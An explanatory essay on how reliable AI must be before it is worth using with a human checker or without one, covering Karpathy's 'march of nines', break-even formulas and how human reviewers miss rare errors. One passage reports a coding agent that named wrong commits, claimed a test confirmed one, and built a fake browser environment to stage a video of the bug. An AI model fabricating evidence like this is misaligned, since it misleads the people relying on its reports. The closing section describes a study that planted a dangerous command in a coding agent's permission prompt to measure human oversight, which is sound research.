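# Which AI tasks are worth automating only at near-perfect reliability

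## Assistance, unsupervised work and reliability

How many mistakes an artificial intelligence (AI) system can make and still be worth using depends a good deal on what happens between its output and its effect on the world. An AI that is often wrong can still help with work where a person checks the result or a failed attempt matters little. Other work gains hardly anything until the AI can run alone and almost never fails. The same job can fall into either group, depending on how people organise it.

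A company might use an AI system to read the 1,000 supplier invoices it receives each month, match each to an order and draft the payment. If the system gets 97% right, about 30 drafts a month will be wrong. A clerk who compares each draft with its invoice before approving it can correct the errors they notice, and will probably still finish sooner than by typing up all 1,000 payments. If the system sends the payments itself, all 30 faulty ones go out. A payment that goes out a day late does little harm, but if one goes to the wrong account, or to a forger who has copied a supplier's letterhead, nobody can try to recover the money until someone notices it is missing. A sensible finance director might therefore buy the system to draft payments but not let it send them, even though its error rate is the same in both cases.

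The version with the clerk is *assistance*, in which a person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect. The version without the clerk is *unsupervised autonomy*, in which the AI's actions take effect without a person reviewing each one. A company that audits fifty payments at the end of every month still runs the system unsupervised in this sense, because the money has gone by the time the auditor looks.

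A system that can send payments is an *AI agent*, an AI that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs or filling in forms, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Some writers, such as Lynch (2026) in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, use "model" for the part that generates text and "agent" only for the software that connects the model to files and computer systems. Lynch complains that this software has lagged far behind the models. When judging reliability, it makes sense to count the two together, because a supplier goes unpaid whether the model misread the invoice or the connecting software dropped a digit.

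### Capability, reliability and nines

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does a task acceptably under the conditions in which people use it. The user decides what is acceptable, since a payment that is a day late may not matter to one company but may lose another a discount. The conditions matter because a system that handles clean, typed invoices in a trial may do worse on what suppliers actually send, which includes photographs of crumpled paper and letters announcing new bank details.

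Engineers often count high reliability in *nines*. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three. In symbols, a system with reliability *r* has −log₁₀(1 − *r*) nines, so the 97% payment system has about one and a half. For the company with 1,000 invoices a month, the scale looks like this:

| Reliability | Nines | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 100 a month |
| 99% | two | 10 a month |
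| 99.9% | three | 1 a month |
| 99.99% | four | 1 every ten months |

The percentages in the left-hand column bunch together at the top, which misleads people. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, points out that going from 90% to 99% is a tenfold improvement, though it looks like one of 9%. The company has a tenth as many wrong payments to chase.

*Capability*, as distinct from reliability, is whether a system can do a task at all. People usually measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, but a benchmark score alone can leave reliability unclear. Suppose the payment system scores 80% on a test set of 100 invoices. It might get the same 80 right on every run and always fail on the 20 in foreign currencies. Or it might be able to handle all 100 but fail unpredictably one time in five. The company could use the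 consistent system by sending foreign invoices to the clerk. If the system were erratic, the clerk would have to check every invoice, because any of them could be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study, treats consistency between runs as one of several dimensions of reliability that are independent of capability.

An AI can be useful to a programmer who checks its work and still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search a project's history between two dates for the change that had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change from outside those dates, then one or two that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one, which it said a test had confirmed. Luu asked for a video of the bug appearing. The video was convincing,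 but something about it felt off. Luu then tried the two versions of the program by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. The next change Codex named was the right one.

The agent could do the task, but it also failed several times in a row and covered one failure with fabricated evidence. Luu still called it "a huge time saver", which makes sense only because Luu was there, was suspicious, and had a way of checking. If the agent had been free to undo the first change it settled on, it would have damaged working code and left the bug in place. The model dates from 2025 and newer ones may well behave better, but the episode was tolerable more because of Luu's supervision than because of the agent's quality.

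### The march of nines

If unsupervised work needs more nines than assistance, it matters how hard nines are to come by. The best-known answer comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led work on self-driving at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked why self-driving had taken so long to get from impressive demonstrations to cars on the road. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, for Karpathy a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.)

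Karpathy replied that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, the robotaxi company, took him on a drive around Palo Alto that was, as far as he could tell, perfect. He thought the product was close, but it took roughly another decade. He explained the delay by saying that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that the rest must follow one at a time: "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He called this a "march of nines" and said the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

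If each nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of work *w*, then the failure rate after a total amount of work *W* is 10^(−*W*/*w*). Failures fall exponentially with effort, which is rapid progress by most standards, but the visible success rate rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. A product that needs four nines still has three quarters of its work ahead when a demonstration that works 90% of the time impresses people. Gorman, who trains software developers, says people overlook this when they see a technology reach 90% and suppose that the last 10% will take a tenth of the time and money already spent.

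The evidence for this pattern is practitioners' recollection, not measurement. Karpathy offered no data and could not say whether the Tesla years had brought two nines or three, the difference between two and a half years per nine and about twenty months. Gorman recalls the same pattern in high-integrity software, where going from 99% to 99.9% was "just as hard again". The work needed for each nine could rise, since the remaining failures are rarer and more varied, or fall, since a better model may remove a whole class of failures at once. The claim is also about work, not years, so a field that does ten times as much work per year should, on Karpathy's terms, add nines ten times as fast.

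Patel questioned whether the lesson from cars applies to other AI. He suggested that much of the decade was spent on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models have from the start. On that view, using them in a new line of work might resemble moving a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much of this the models really provide, and said they were still fallible and had many gaps. He agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything that touches the physical world. The warning about demonstrations still applies, but the analogy gives little guidance on how many years each added nine of reliability takes outside the car industry.

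Karpathy also limited the long march to tasks where the consequences of failure are too severe, which excludes many tasks. People who quote his argument tend to omit this limit. He included production software, because one mistake can leak the personal details of millions of people, but excluded most "vibe coding", his own term for describing a program in plain words and letting the AI write it. Some programming therefore needs near-perfect reliability and some does not, as is also true of paying invoices.

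He also did not expect companies to wait for the last nine of reliability before using AI at all. In call centres, where the work is repetitive and wholly digital, he looked forward to an "autonomy slider", with AI systems handling perhaps 80% of the volume and passing the other 20% to people, who would each supervise a team of five AI systems.

### What Karpathy has said about coding agents since

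Two months after the interview, Karpathy's account of coding agents changed sharply. In October he had said that agents "just don't work" and that making them work would take about a decade. He said this partly because he had a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or an intern. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted at the time, in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he prefers to use the word differently.

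The definition does not explain everything, because Karpathy's own working habits also changed. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents; in December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". His example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes without help and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In March he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December, as Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line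 of code in months*.

Most of this concerns assistance, and Karpathy's views on supervision changed much less, so it is not a retraction of the march of nines. In January he advised anyone whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk", because their errors had shifted from syntax slips to subtle conceptual mistakes of the kind a hasty junior developer makes. In the February post he still wanted human direction, judgement and oversight. An agent did run the lights, heating and pool at his home on instructions sent by text message, but there a wrong action mostly means a cold room. It also ran the security functions, where the consequences of an error are less obvious.

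In a talk in the spring of 2026, Karpathy was still comparing agents to interns. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* gives an example close to the supplier payments. Customers of an app he built logged in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent that wrote the code matched purchases to accounts by email address. Many people use one address for Google and another for paying, so a customer could pay and receive nothing. Karpathy saw that the app needed a permanent ID for each user. An error in one drafted payment affects only that payment, but this error in the code would affect every customer who used different addresses, and a quick test with matching addresses would not reveal it.

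Two facts affect how much weight Karpathy's later remarks deserve. First, he joined Anthropic, which sells coding agents, in May 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Everything quoted above predates the move. Second, most people, including programmers, judge AI by the systems sold to the public. In October 2026, Karpathy guessed that only about 5,000 people in the world could use the laboratories' strongest internal systems, according to *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

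### Which tasks, and in what order

Some tasks are worth automating only when AI is almost perfectly reliable, while others are worth automating at much lower reliability. The reliability a task needs depends partly on how much harm an error does, how hard it is to find the error in time, and how many steps must all go right before the work has any value.

Unsupervised AI needs near-perfect reliability when its failures would do serious harm, but the person who runs it does not always suffer that harm. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026), an engineer's argument for reading what AI writes, allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, software that people make for their own use, and cyberattacks. The first two are fairly harmless, but in the third the attacker accepts the risk of faulty code and uses it against somebody else. If that is right, some dangerous kinds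 of unsupervised AI could arrive well before AI that a careful company would allow to pay its suppliers. Society would then have had less practice with reliable machines by the time harmful uses arrived than if every unsupervised use had to wait for 99.9% or 99.99% reliability.

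## How reliable an AI must be before it is worth using

An AI is worth using on a task when it leaves its user better off than the best alternative would. The *break-even reliability* is the reliability above which this is true, so it depends on the alternative. The company with 1,000 supplier invoices a month can make a payment in three ways: a clerk does it alone, an AI drafts it for the clerk to check, or the AI sends it unsupervised. The break-even point between any two can be calculated with simple algebra.

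### Deriving the thresholds

In this section, *p* is the AI's reliability, *c* is the cost of running it once, and *B* is the value of a correct result. The cost of a person doing the task is *r* (in the formula for nines, *r* stood for reliability). The *checking cost*, *k*, is the time or money needed to check whether one output is acceptable. An *undetected error* is a failure that takes effect because no person or system caught it, and *L* is the loss it causes beyond the missing result.

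Assume for now that checking is perfect, although real checkers miss things. Assume also that a person who does the task always gets it right, and that *B* is larger than *r*, so the task is worth a person's time.

A person working alone then produces a net value of

*B* − *r*.

With assistance, the company pays for the AI and the check every time. With probability 1 − *p* the output is wrong, and the person does the task again from scratch. The expected value is

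*B* − *c* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*r*.

This is larger than *B* − *r* when *pr* is larger than *k* + *c*. Assistance therefore beats human work when

*p* > (*k* + *c*)/*r*.

An unsupervised AI produces *B* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong, which gives

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

Comparing this with assistance, the running cost *c* drops out, and autonomy wins when

1 − *p* < *k*/(*B* + *L* − *r*).

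The denominator of that fraction is the extra cost of missing an error. A missed error loses the value of the result, *B*, and causes damage, *L*, while an error that the clerk catches costs only *r* to fix. Autonomy must also be better than having a person work alone, which is true when 1 − *p* is less than (*r* − *c*)/(*B* + *L*).

Take a task with *B* = 100, *r* = 60, *k* = 10 and *c* = 1. Assistance pays once *p* exceeds 11/60, or about 18%, so the AI can be wrong four times out of five and still save the clerk some time. That figure is the same whatever the value of *L*, because a perfect check lets no error through. The thresholds for autonomy depend heavily on *L*:

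| Loss from an undetected error (*L*) | Autonomy beats a person alone above | Autonomy beats assistance above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 75% |
| 100 | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% | 99.04% |
| 10,000 | 99.42% | 99.90% |
| 100,000 | 99.94% | 99.99% |

### Where the need for nines comes from

When *L* is much larger than *B* and *r*, autonomy becomes better than assistance once the error rate falls below roughly *k*/*L*, the cost of a check divided by the loss from an undetected error. A tenfold increase in the loss or a tenfold fall in the cost of checking therefore adds one nine to the reliability that autonomy needs. If an AI makes one error in 500 and each undetected error costs 10,000, a check that costs 10 prevents a loss of 20 on average, so checking is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about one in 1,000.

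When checks are cheap, removing them also saves less. In the example, a perfect AI is worth 99 unsupervised and 89 with a clerk still checking, a difference of *k*, the cost of the check. If the check cost 1 instead of 10, the AI would need to be 99.99% reliable at *L* = 10,000 to be worth running unsupervised, and removing the check would gain at most 1 per task. That may still be worthwhile over a million tasks, or where checkers are hard to hire, but it probably isn't over a few hundred.

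As the checking cost *k* approaches *r*, assistance stops saving anything, and the choice is between the AI alone and the person alone. At *L* = 10,000, the reliability the AI needs then falls from 99.90%, but only to 99.42%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a threshold of the same form from a model of checking in which longer checks find more errors. If a faulty draft takes an average of five minutes to spot and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if missed, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Lijo also gave an AI reviewer drafts of financial briefs to check, and told it how often the drafts were wrong, that a full check took 27 minutes, and that a missed error wasted ten hours. On those figures, checking everything was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. At a stated rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews,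 and at 10% and above it checked every line in every review. This was one model calculating from figures it had been given, and people may behave quite differently.

The user also has to know *p*, which requires testing. As Lijo points out, it takes about 3/*q* consecutive checked cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*. For an error rate of 0.1%, that means about 3,000 cases. The company with the invoices would need three months of error-free drafts before it let the AI send payments on those terms. The clerk is already checking the drafts, so collecting this evidence would take no extra checking.

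### Some measured values

Measurements of *r* and *k* for the same task are scarce. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations, has both for 220 tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. *GDPval* uses the assistance formula above, with minutes in place of money, and defines *p* as the share of attempts that graders preferred to an expert's own work. The models took only a few minutes to generate an attempt, so the break-even point is about 27 or 28%.

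GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. o4-mini, at 29.1%, roughly broke even at 1.02 times, and GPT-5, at 39%, reached 1.12 times. These models are long out of date, but the two human times matter more here than the scores. The criterion is also strict, since it counts an attempt as good as the expert's as a failure and assumes that the expert then starts over.

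Lijo relaxes both assumptions and finds that GPT-5 speeds up work by between 1.12 and 3.56 times. The speed-up would not exceed 3.56 even if every attempt were perfect, because reviewing an attempt takes 27% of the time needed to do the work. Better models can raise this limit only if their work is also quicker to check. *GDPval* calculates that GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as an expert if nobody reviews its work. It also warns that its analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes (*L*), so this figure does not show that unsupervised use would be worthwhile.

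*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, gives an idea of *p*. Experienced workers rated AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of task that involve text, using a scale that separates output that is useful after editing from output that is usable as delivered. Across 41 models, 60% of responses were usable as delivered. For the best models of late 2025, the rate was more than 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If the trend continues, the rate would reach 88 to 97% on most tasks by 2030.

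In the worked example, 60% reliability is far more than an AI needs to be useful as an assistant, but too little to make running it unsupervised the better choice, even when errors do no damage. An AI at 97% should run unsupervised only if an undetected error costs less than about 290, or three times the value of a correct result. Mertens and colleagues measure potential automation by whether output is "usable as delivered". That is reasonable for tasks where failures do little damage, but for other tasks it is more a measure of how much editing people will be spared.

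The formulas treat *c* as fixed, although a company can often buy more reliability. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated what accuracy costs in computer vision, where each further gain takes disproportionately more data and computing. For a simple two-way classification, a small system saved 80% of the labour, while one with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times the size saved 91%. If each company had to build its own systems, it would be worth automating only 10.8% (measured by pay) of the work that computer vision could in principle do, and most of that only partly.

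Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But they also find that if a single system served the whole economy, full automation would be the cheapest choice for 95.8% of this work, because so many users would share the cost of the extra accuracy. They regard that figure as an upper bound. Many companies already share large general-purpose models, though, so the assumption that each firm pays for its own extra accuracy seems weaker than the assumption that all firms share one system.

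### What moves a task from one group to the other

How reliable an unsupervised AI must be depends mostly on five properties of the task: how much is lost per failure, whether the failure can be reversed, how hard the output is to check, how much time there is to intervene, and whether the AI can decline a case. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) suggests that users' tolerance for small imperfections depends on the stakes, reversibility and how hard the output is to check. In some kinds of work, the time to intervene and the ability to decline a case matter just as much.

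The loss per failure, *L*, is often the hardest of the five to estimate, but it is possible to work backwards to the loss at which using AI stops being worthwhile. Lijo does this for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who had also been shown how to prompt it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was therefore worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A manager who cannot put a figure on *L* can usually say whether it is more or less than that. The decision depends on the loss the decision-maker expects to bear, which may be a small part of the total.

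Being able to undo an action reduces harm only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong payment costs a company 10,000 if it goes unnoticed for a week but only 50 if someone spots it the same day, which happens 99 times in 100. The average loss falls to about 150, and letting the AI make payments on its own becomes better than having it assist a person at about 95% reliability instead of 99.9%. Holding every payment for a day before the bank releases it might therefore help the company as much as a far better AI would.

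The effort needed to check AI output varies enormously between tasks that look equally difficult. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, says it is easy to verify whether an image looks good, a sudoku solution is valid or code passes a particular test, but hard to verify whether an academic paper is any good or code meets its full specification. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely adopted uses of generative AI because people could judge the results in seconds. By the formulas above, AI assistance is worth using for these tasks even at very low reliability. Whether they need near-perfect reliability to run without human checking depends on the loss from an error, which is usually small for a bad picture.

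An AI that can decline a case does not have to be reliable on all of them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with a safe two-metre span and a dangerous eight-metre one. The average span is five metres, but somebody at a random point on the bridge is on the long span 80% of the time, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate six metres would wrongly judge the bridge safe from its five-metre average. If the pylons are visible, though, the same person can cross the short spans and turn back at the long ones.

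An AI that is too unreliable to use blindly can still be valuable to someone who knows where it fails. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a reviewer has no basis for checking only part of a tool's output if the tool gives no sign of its confidence, but a tool that cited sources and stated its confidence cut the share needing review to 49%. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) wants AI providers to report performance by category of task as well as a single score, so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own work.

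### Six hard cases

How well spam filtering tolerates errors depends on what happens to a blocked message. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues showed in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000) that if blocking a legitimate message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If the filter only flags suspicious messages, the two errors are about equally bad (λ = 1) and the threshold is 50%. If it returns them to the sender with a request to try a private address, λ might be 9 and the threshold 90%. If it deletes them, a λ of 999 is reasonable and the threshold is 99.9%.

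These figures refer to the filter's confidence about a single message, but the same reasoning applies to its overall success rate. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* found that one such filter caught most spam with few false alarms, but was still not viable if it deleted what it blocked. With the safety nets, the same filter was clearly useful.

Live translation leaves almost no time to intervene, and the people who need it can't check it. Its uses differ most in how much harm an error can do. A tourist who orders lunch through a translation app can point at the menu if the waiter looks puzzled, and the alternative is usually no translation at all. A doctor who asks about allergies through the same app may get a fluent but wrong answer that neither doctor nor patient has reason to doubt. A hospital with an interpreter on call should therefore require the app to be far more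 reliable than a tourist would, while a hospital without one might reasonably accept a less reliable app and have staff ask important questions twice in different words.

Much of the checking on a tax return is mechanical, and there is plenty of time to do it before the deadline. Cunningham gives tax returns as an example of work that an AI could verify rule by rule. However, a return can satisfy every rule and still leave out the income on a form that the client forgot to hand over. Checking the arithmetic is easy, but checking the return against the client's actual finances for the year is harder, and often only the client can do it. An AI that prepares returns for the client to read through is useful at modest reliability, but one that files them alone needs either very few errors or a tax authority that is lenient about corrections.

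Merging code, which means adding a change to the shared version of a program, needs near-perfect reliability in some projects but not in others. In many projects, automatic tests catch a faulty change before it reaches users, and programmers can undo one that gets past the tests. An extra check then helps little. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) measured what happened when a specialist AI reviewed changes before the tests ran. The review added 5.6 seconds on average to a sound change and saved 8.8 seconds on a faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than about 39% of changes were faulty.

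The figure is that high because the tests would have caught these faults anyway, a few seconds later. It does not apply to faults that tests miss, such as the one in Karpathy's app, where customers could pay and receive nothing. People cannot review everything, either. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that making code easier to generate moves the backlog to verification, and expects companies to automate low-risk checks and reserve human review for high-risk ones.

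If an AI marks a suspected tumour on a medical scan, a radiologist can check that spot fairly quickly. If it reports that the scan is clear, the radiologist can only check by reading the whole scan, which is the original task. Li and colleagues use radiology as their running example of partial automation, with an AI that sorts normal scans from abnormal ones and leaves the finer decisions to the radiologist. That would save a lot of work. But if nobody rechecks the scans it calls normal, the AI is working unsupervised on those scans, and nobody catches the error when it misses a cancer. Even partial automation may therefore need several nines of reliability on the decision to call a scan normal.

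In driving, supervision takes nearly as much effort as the work itself. A person who must be ready to take the wheel within a second or two cannot do much else, so *k* is close to *r* and assistance frees hardly any of the driver's time, though it may make the trip safer or less tiring. The large saving comes only when nobody has to watch. But crashes are irreversible, and it is hard for the system to decline a case at 100 kilometres an hour, since stopping in the road can be dangerous too. A very large *L* is enough to require near-perfect reliability here, whether or not checking is easy.

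### Against a single accuracy threshold

*95% is Not All You Need*, a talk on work by the economists Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, rejects the "95% Rule", the common idea that an AI becomes usable once it passes some level of accuracy. In their model, an AI competes with human checking and with a more limited tool that can detect when it has no answer.

*95% Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, Fong's discussant slides on the work, sets out the model. A decision-maker faces several equally likely possibilities, such as a doctor's list of diagnoses, and must choose the action that fits the true one. The right action brings a gain, a wrong one brings a loss, and doing nothing brings neither. Three tools are available, each at a price. The first is a test that shows for certain whether a possibility is true, but checks only one at a time. The second is a statistical method that finds the truth with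 some probability and otherwise reports that it has found nothing. The third is an AI that always names one possibility and is right more often than the statistical method, but does not indicate when it is wrong.

The most accurate tool can be the worst choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a right action gains 100, a wrong one loses 10,000, and a free AI is right 95% of the time. Acting on its guesses yields 95 − 500, an average loss of 405 per decision. A free statistical method that finds the answer only 60% of the time but never causes a wrong action yields an average gain of 60. If a test costs 10, the best of these simple plans is to test the AI's guess and do nothing if the guess fails, which yields 85. If a test costs more than 100, no test is worth buying, and the decision-maker should ignore the AI and use the statistical method.

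Fong describes two main results. The first is that when mistakes do great harm and checking is very burdensome, even a highly accurate AI may go unused. The second is that when using the AI makes sense, people should check its output, or try the statistical method first, as long as the burden of those safeguards is small compared with the harm from the errors they prevent. A free AI that nobody checks is worth following only if its accuracy exceeds *L*/(*B* + *L*), where *L* is the loss from a wrong action and *B* is now the gain from a right one. This threshold is 95% only when the loss is exactly 19 times the gain, so the 95% Rule is correct only at that ratio.

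As Fong notes, the model assumes that human checking is perfect and that the AI never detects its own errors. The second assumption is too pessimistic about systems that can report a usable level of confidence, but relaxing it strengthens the case against a single threshold. In the example, an AI that answered correctly 90% of the time and otherwise gave no answer would be worth 90 without checking, while the AI that always answers and is right 95% of the time loses 405. Bryan and Gans (2026) conclude in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that developers generally don't make a model most valuable by training it for the highest overall accuracy.

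### Near-perfect compared with what

Strictly speaking, few tasks have value only at near-perfect reliability. In the first worked example, with *L* = 10,000, autonomy overtakes assistance at 99.9% reliability. An AI with 99.5% reliability is still worth 48.5 per task unsupervised, compared with 40 for a person working alone. It looks inadequate only because the same AI is worth 88.7 with a clerk checking it. People who call such an AI useless below 99.9% usually mean that it is not yet worth using unsupervised.

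The claim that an AI is worth using only at near-perfect reliability can be literally true when the user cannot check the output, has nobody else to ask, and faces a loss far larger than the possible gain. An app that tells walkers which wild mushrooms are safe to eat comes close. A correct answer gains them a meal, but a wrong one may kill them, and an app that is right 99% of the time is worse than no app. With *B* = 100, *L* = 10,000 and *c* = 1, the app does harm on average below 99.02% reliability and is worth 99 at 100%, so its entire value appears within the last percentage point. Even this result depends on comparing the app with an alternative, leaving the mushrooms alone. It also depends on the app having to answer every time. An app that identified only three species it could not mistake, and refused to discuss the rest, might be useful much sooner.

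The most common alternative is a person, and people make mistakes too. If a person working alone makes an undetected error with probability *h*, an unsupervised AI does better when

1 − *p* < *h* + (*r* − *c*)/(*B* + *L*).

With *L* = 10,000 and a person who fails once in 100 tasks, the AI needs to be 98.4% reliable instead of 99.42%. As *L* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the condition becomes that the AI should fail no more often than the person it replaces. That may be easy if the person is a careless clerk. But human drivers crash on very few trips, so an AI that only matched them would already need near-perfect reliability on each trip.

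## When a human check can stand in for reliability

The case for assistance so far has rested on a clerk who catches every error. Real checkers miss some. If *d* is the checker's *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that the checker notices, then the share of tasks that end in an undetected error is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Suppose the AI that drafts supplier payments gets 95% right and the clerk catches 80% of its mistakes. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong and 10 of those go out. A new version gets 99% right. The clerk now sees a bad draft once in 100 instead of once in 20, pays less attention, and catches only 30% of the mistakes. Of 1,000 drafts, 10 are wrong and 7 of those go out. The AI makes 80% fewer errors, but the company sends only 30% fewer bad payments.

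A checker who catches a fraction *d* of the AI's errors adds −log₁₀(1 − *d*) nines of reliability. Catching 90% of errors adds only one nine, catching 80% adds 0.70, and catching 30% adds 0.15. The clerk's decline from 80% to 30% therefore cancels 0.55 of the 0.70 nines that the new AI gained.

### Assistance needs reliability too

As before, a missed error costs *B* + *L* and a caught one only *r*, so with an imperfect check assistance is worth

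*B* − *c* − *k* − (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)(*B* + *L*)].

With the same figures as before (*B* = 100, *r* = 60, *k* = 10, *c* = 1), assistance beats a person working alone when the AI's reliability is above these levels:

| Loss from an undetected error (*L*) | Checker catches all errors | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 28% | 44% |
| 100 | 18% | 44% | 69% |
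| 1,000 | 18% | 82% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 97.6% | 99.3% |

With a fairly good checker and a loss of 10,000, the AI has to be right nearly 98% of the time before it is worth using even for drafts. With a poor checker it needs 99.3%, only slightly below the 99.42% it would need without a checker to beat a person. The table slightly understates the case for assistance, since it still assumes that a person working alone makes no mistakes. But it does mean that a human check can replace reliability only if the checker catches nearly everything or a missed error does little harm.

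A check that catches fewer errors is also worth dropping at a lower level of reliability. Autonomy beats assistance when 1 − *p* is less than *k*/[*d*(*B* + *L* − *r*)]. At *L* = 10,000 and a catch rate of 30%, that happens above 99.67% reliability instead of 99.90%.

### Why catch rates fall

Some of the fall is sensible. In Lijo's model of checking, a checker who knows the error rate and wants to waste as little time as possible spends less time checking as errors get rarer. In the earlier example, where checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, the best catch rate is about 83% at an error rate of 5% and only 15% at 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts have errors that go undetected. Improving the AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until the AI is good enough for checking to stop altogether.

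A careful reviewer can therefore still have a low catch rate. The problem is *automation complacency*, in which people trust a system more than its record justifies and check too little. Lijo induced something similar in an AI reviewer by telling it that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

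In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch over the rest. Because the system usually runs smoothly, those people lose the practice and the grasp of the situation they need when it fails. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, pairs her argument with two experiments. In Norman Mackworth's clock tests of 1948 to 1950, people watched for rare irregular signals, and their detection rate dropped steeply within the first half hour. In a flight simulation that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people with an automated warning aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3%.

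*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) applies Bainbridge's point to AI agents. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a running system breaks, and to call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein worries that the agents will fail and make things worse before they call anyone. The engineer would then have to deal with a fault that was already too hard for the agents, as well as any damage they had added. This is a prediction, but it suggests that a human check may come too late as well as miss things.

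### Rare errors

Mackworth's subjects were watching for brief signals, whereas a clerk can look at a draft for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and airport screeners can do the same, because the image stays in front of them until they move on. They still miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half the images, and 30% when it appeared in 1% of them.

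Professionals show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was giving them bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on their answers, but this also raised false alarms. In an experiment with 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) traced the misses largely to drifting attention.

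*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies these findings to AI, arguing that more accurate output can take more effort to verify because errors become rarer and inspectors miss a larger share of them. The direction of this effect seems right, but its size remains uncertain. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, when targets became 50 times rarer, the share of images with a missed target still fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, because the higher miss rate offset only part of the benefit of having fewer targets. If a catch rate drops from 80% to 30% when errors become only five times rarer, something besides rarity is probably contributing, such as fatigue or misplaced trust.

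### What people catch in AI output

Direct measurements of how well people catch errors in AI output are fairly discouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to notice an omission as a false statement.

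The largest test was of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask the user's permission by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

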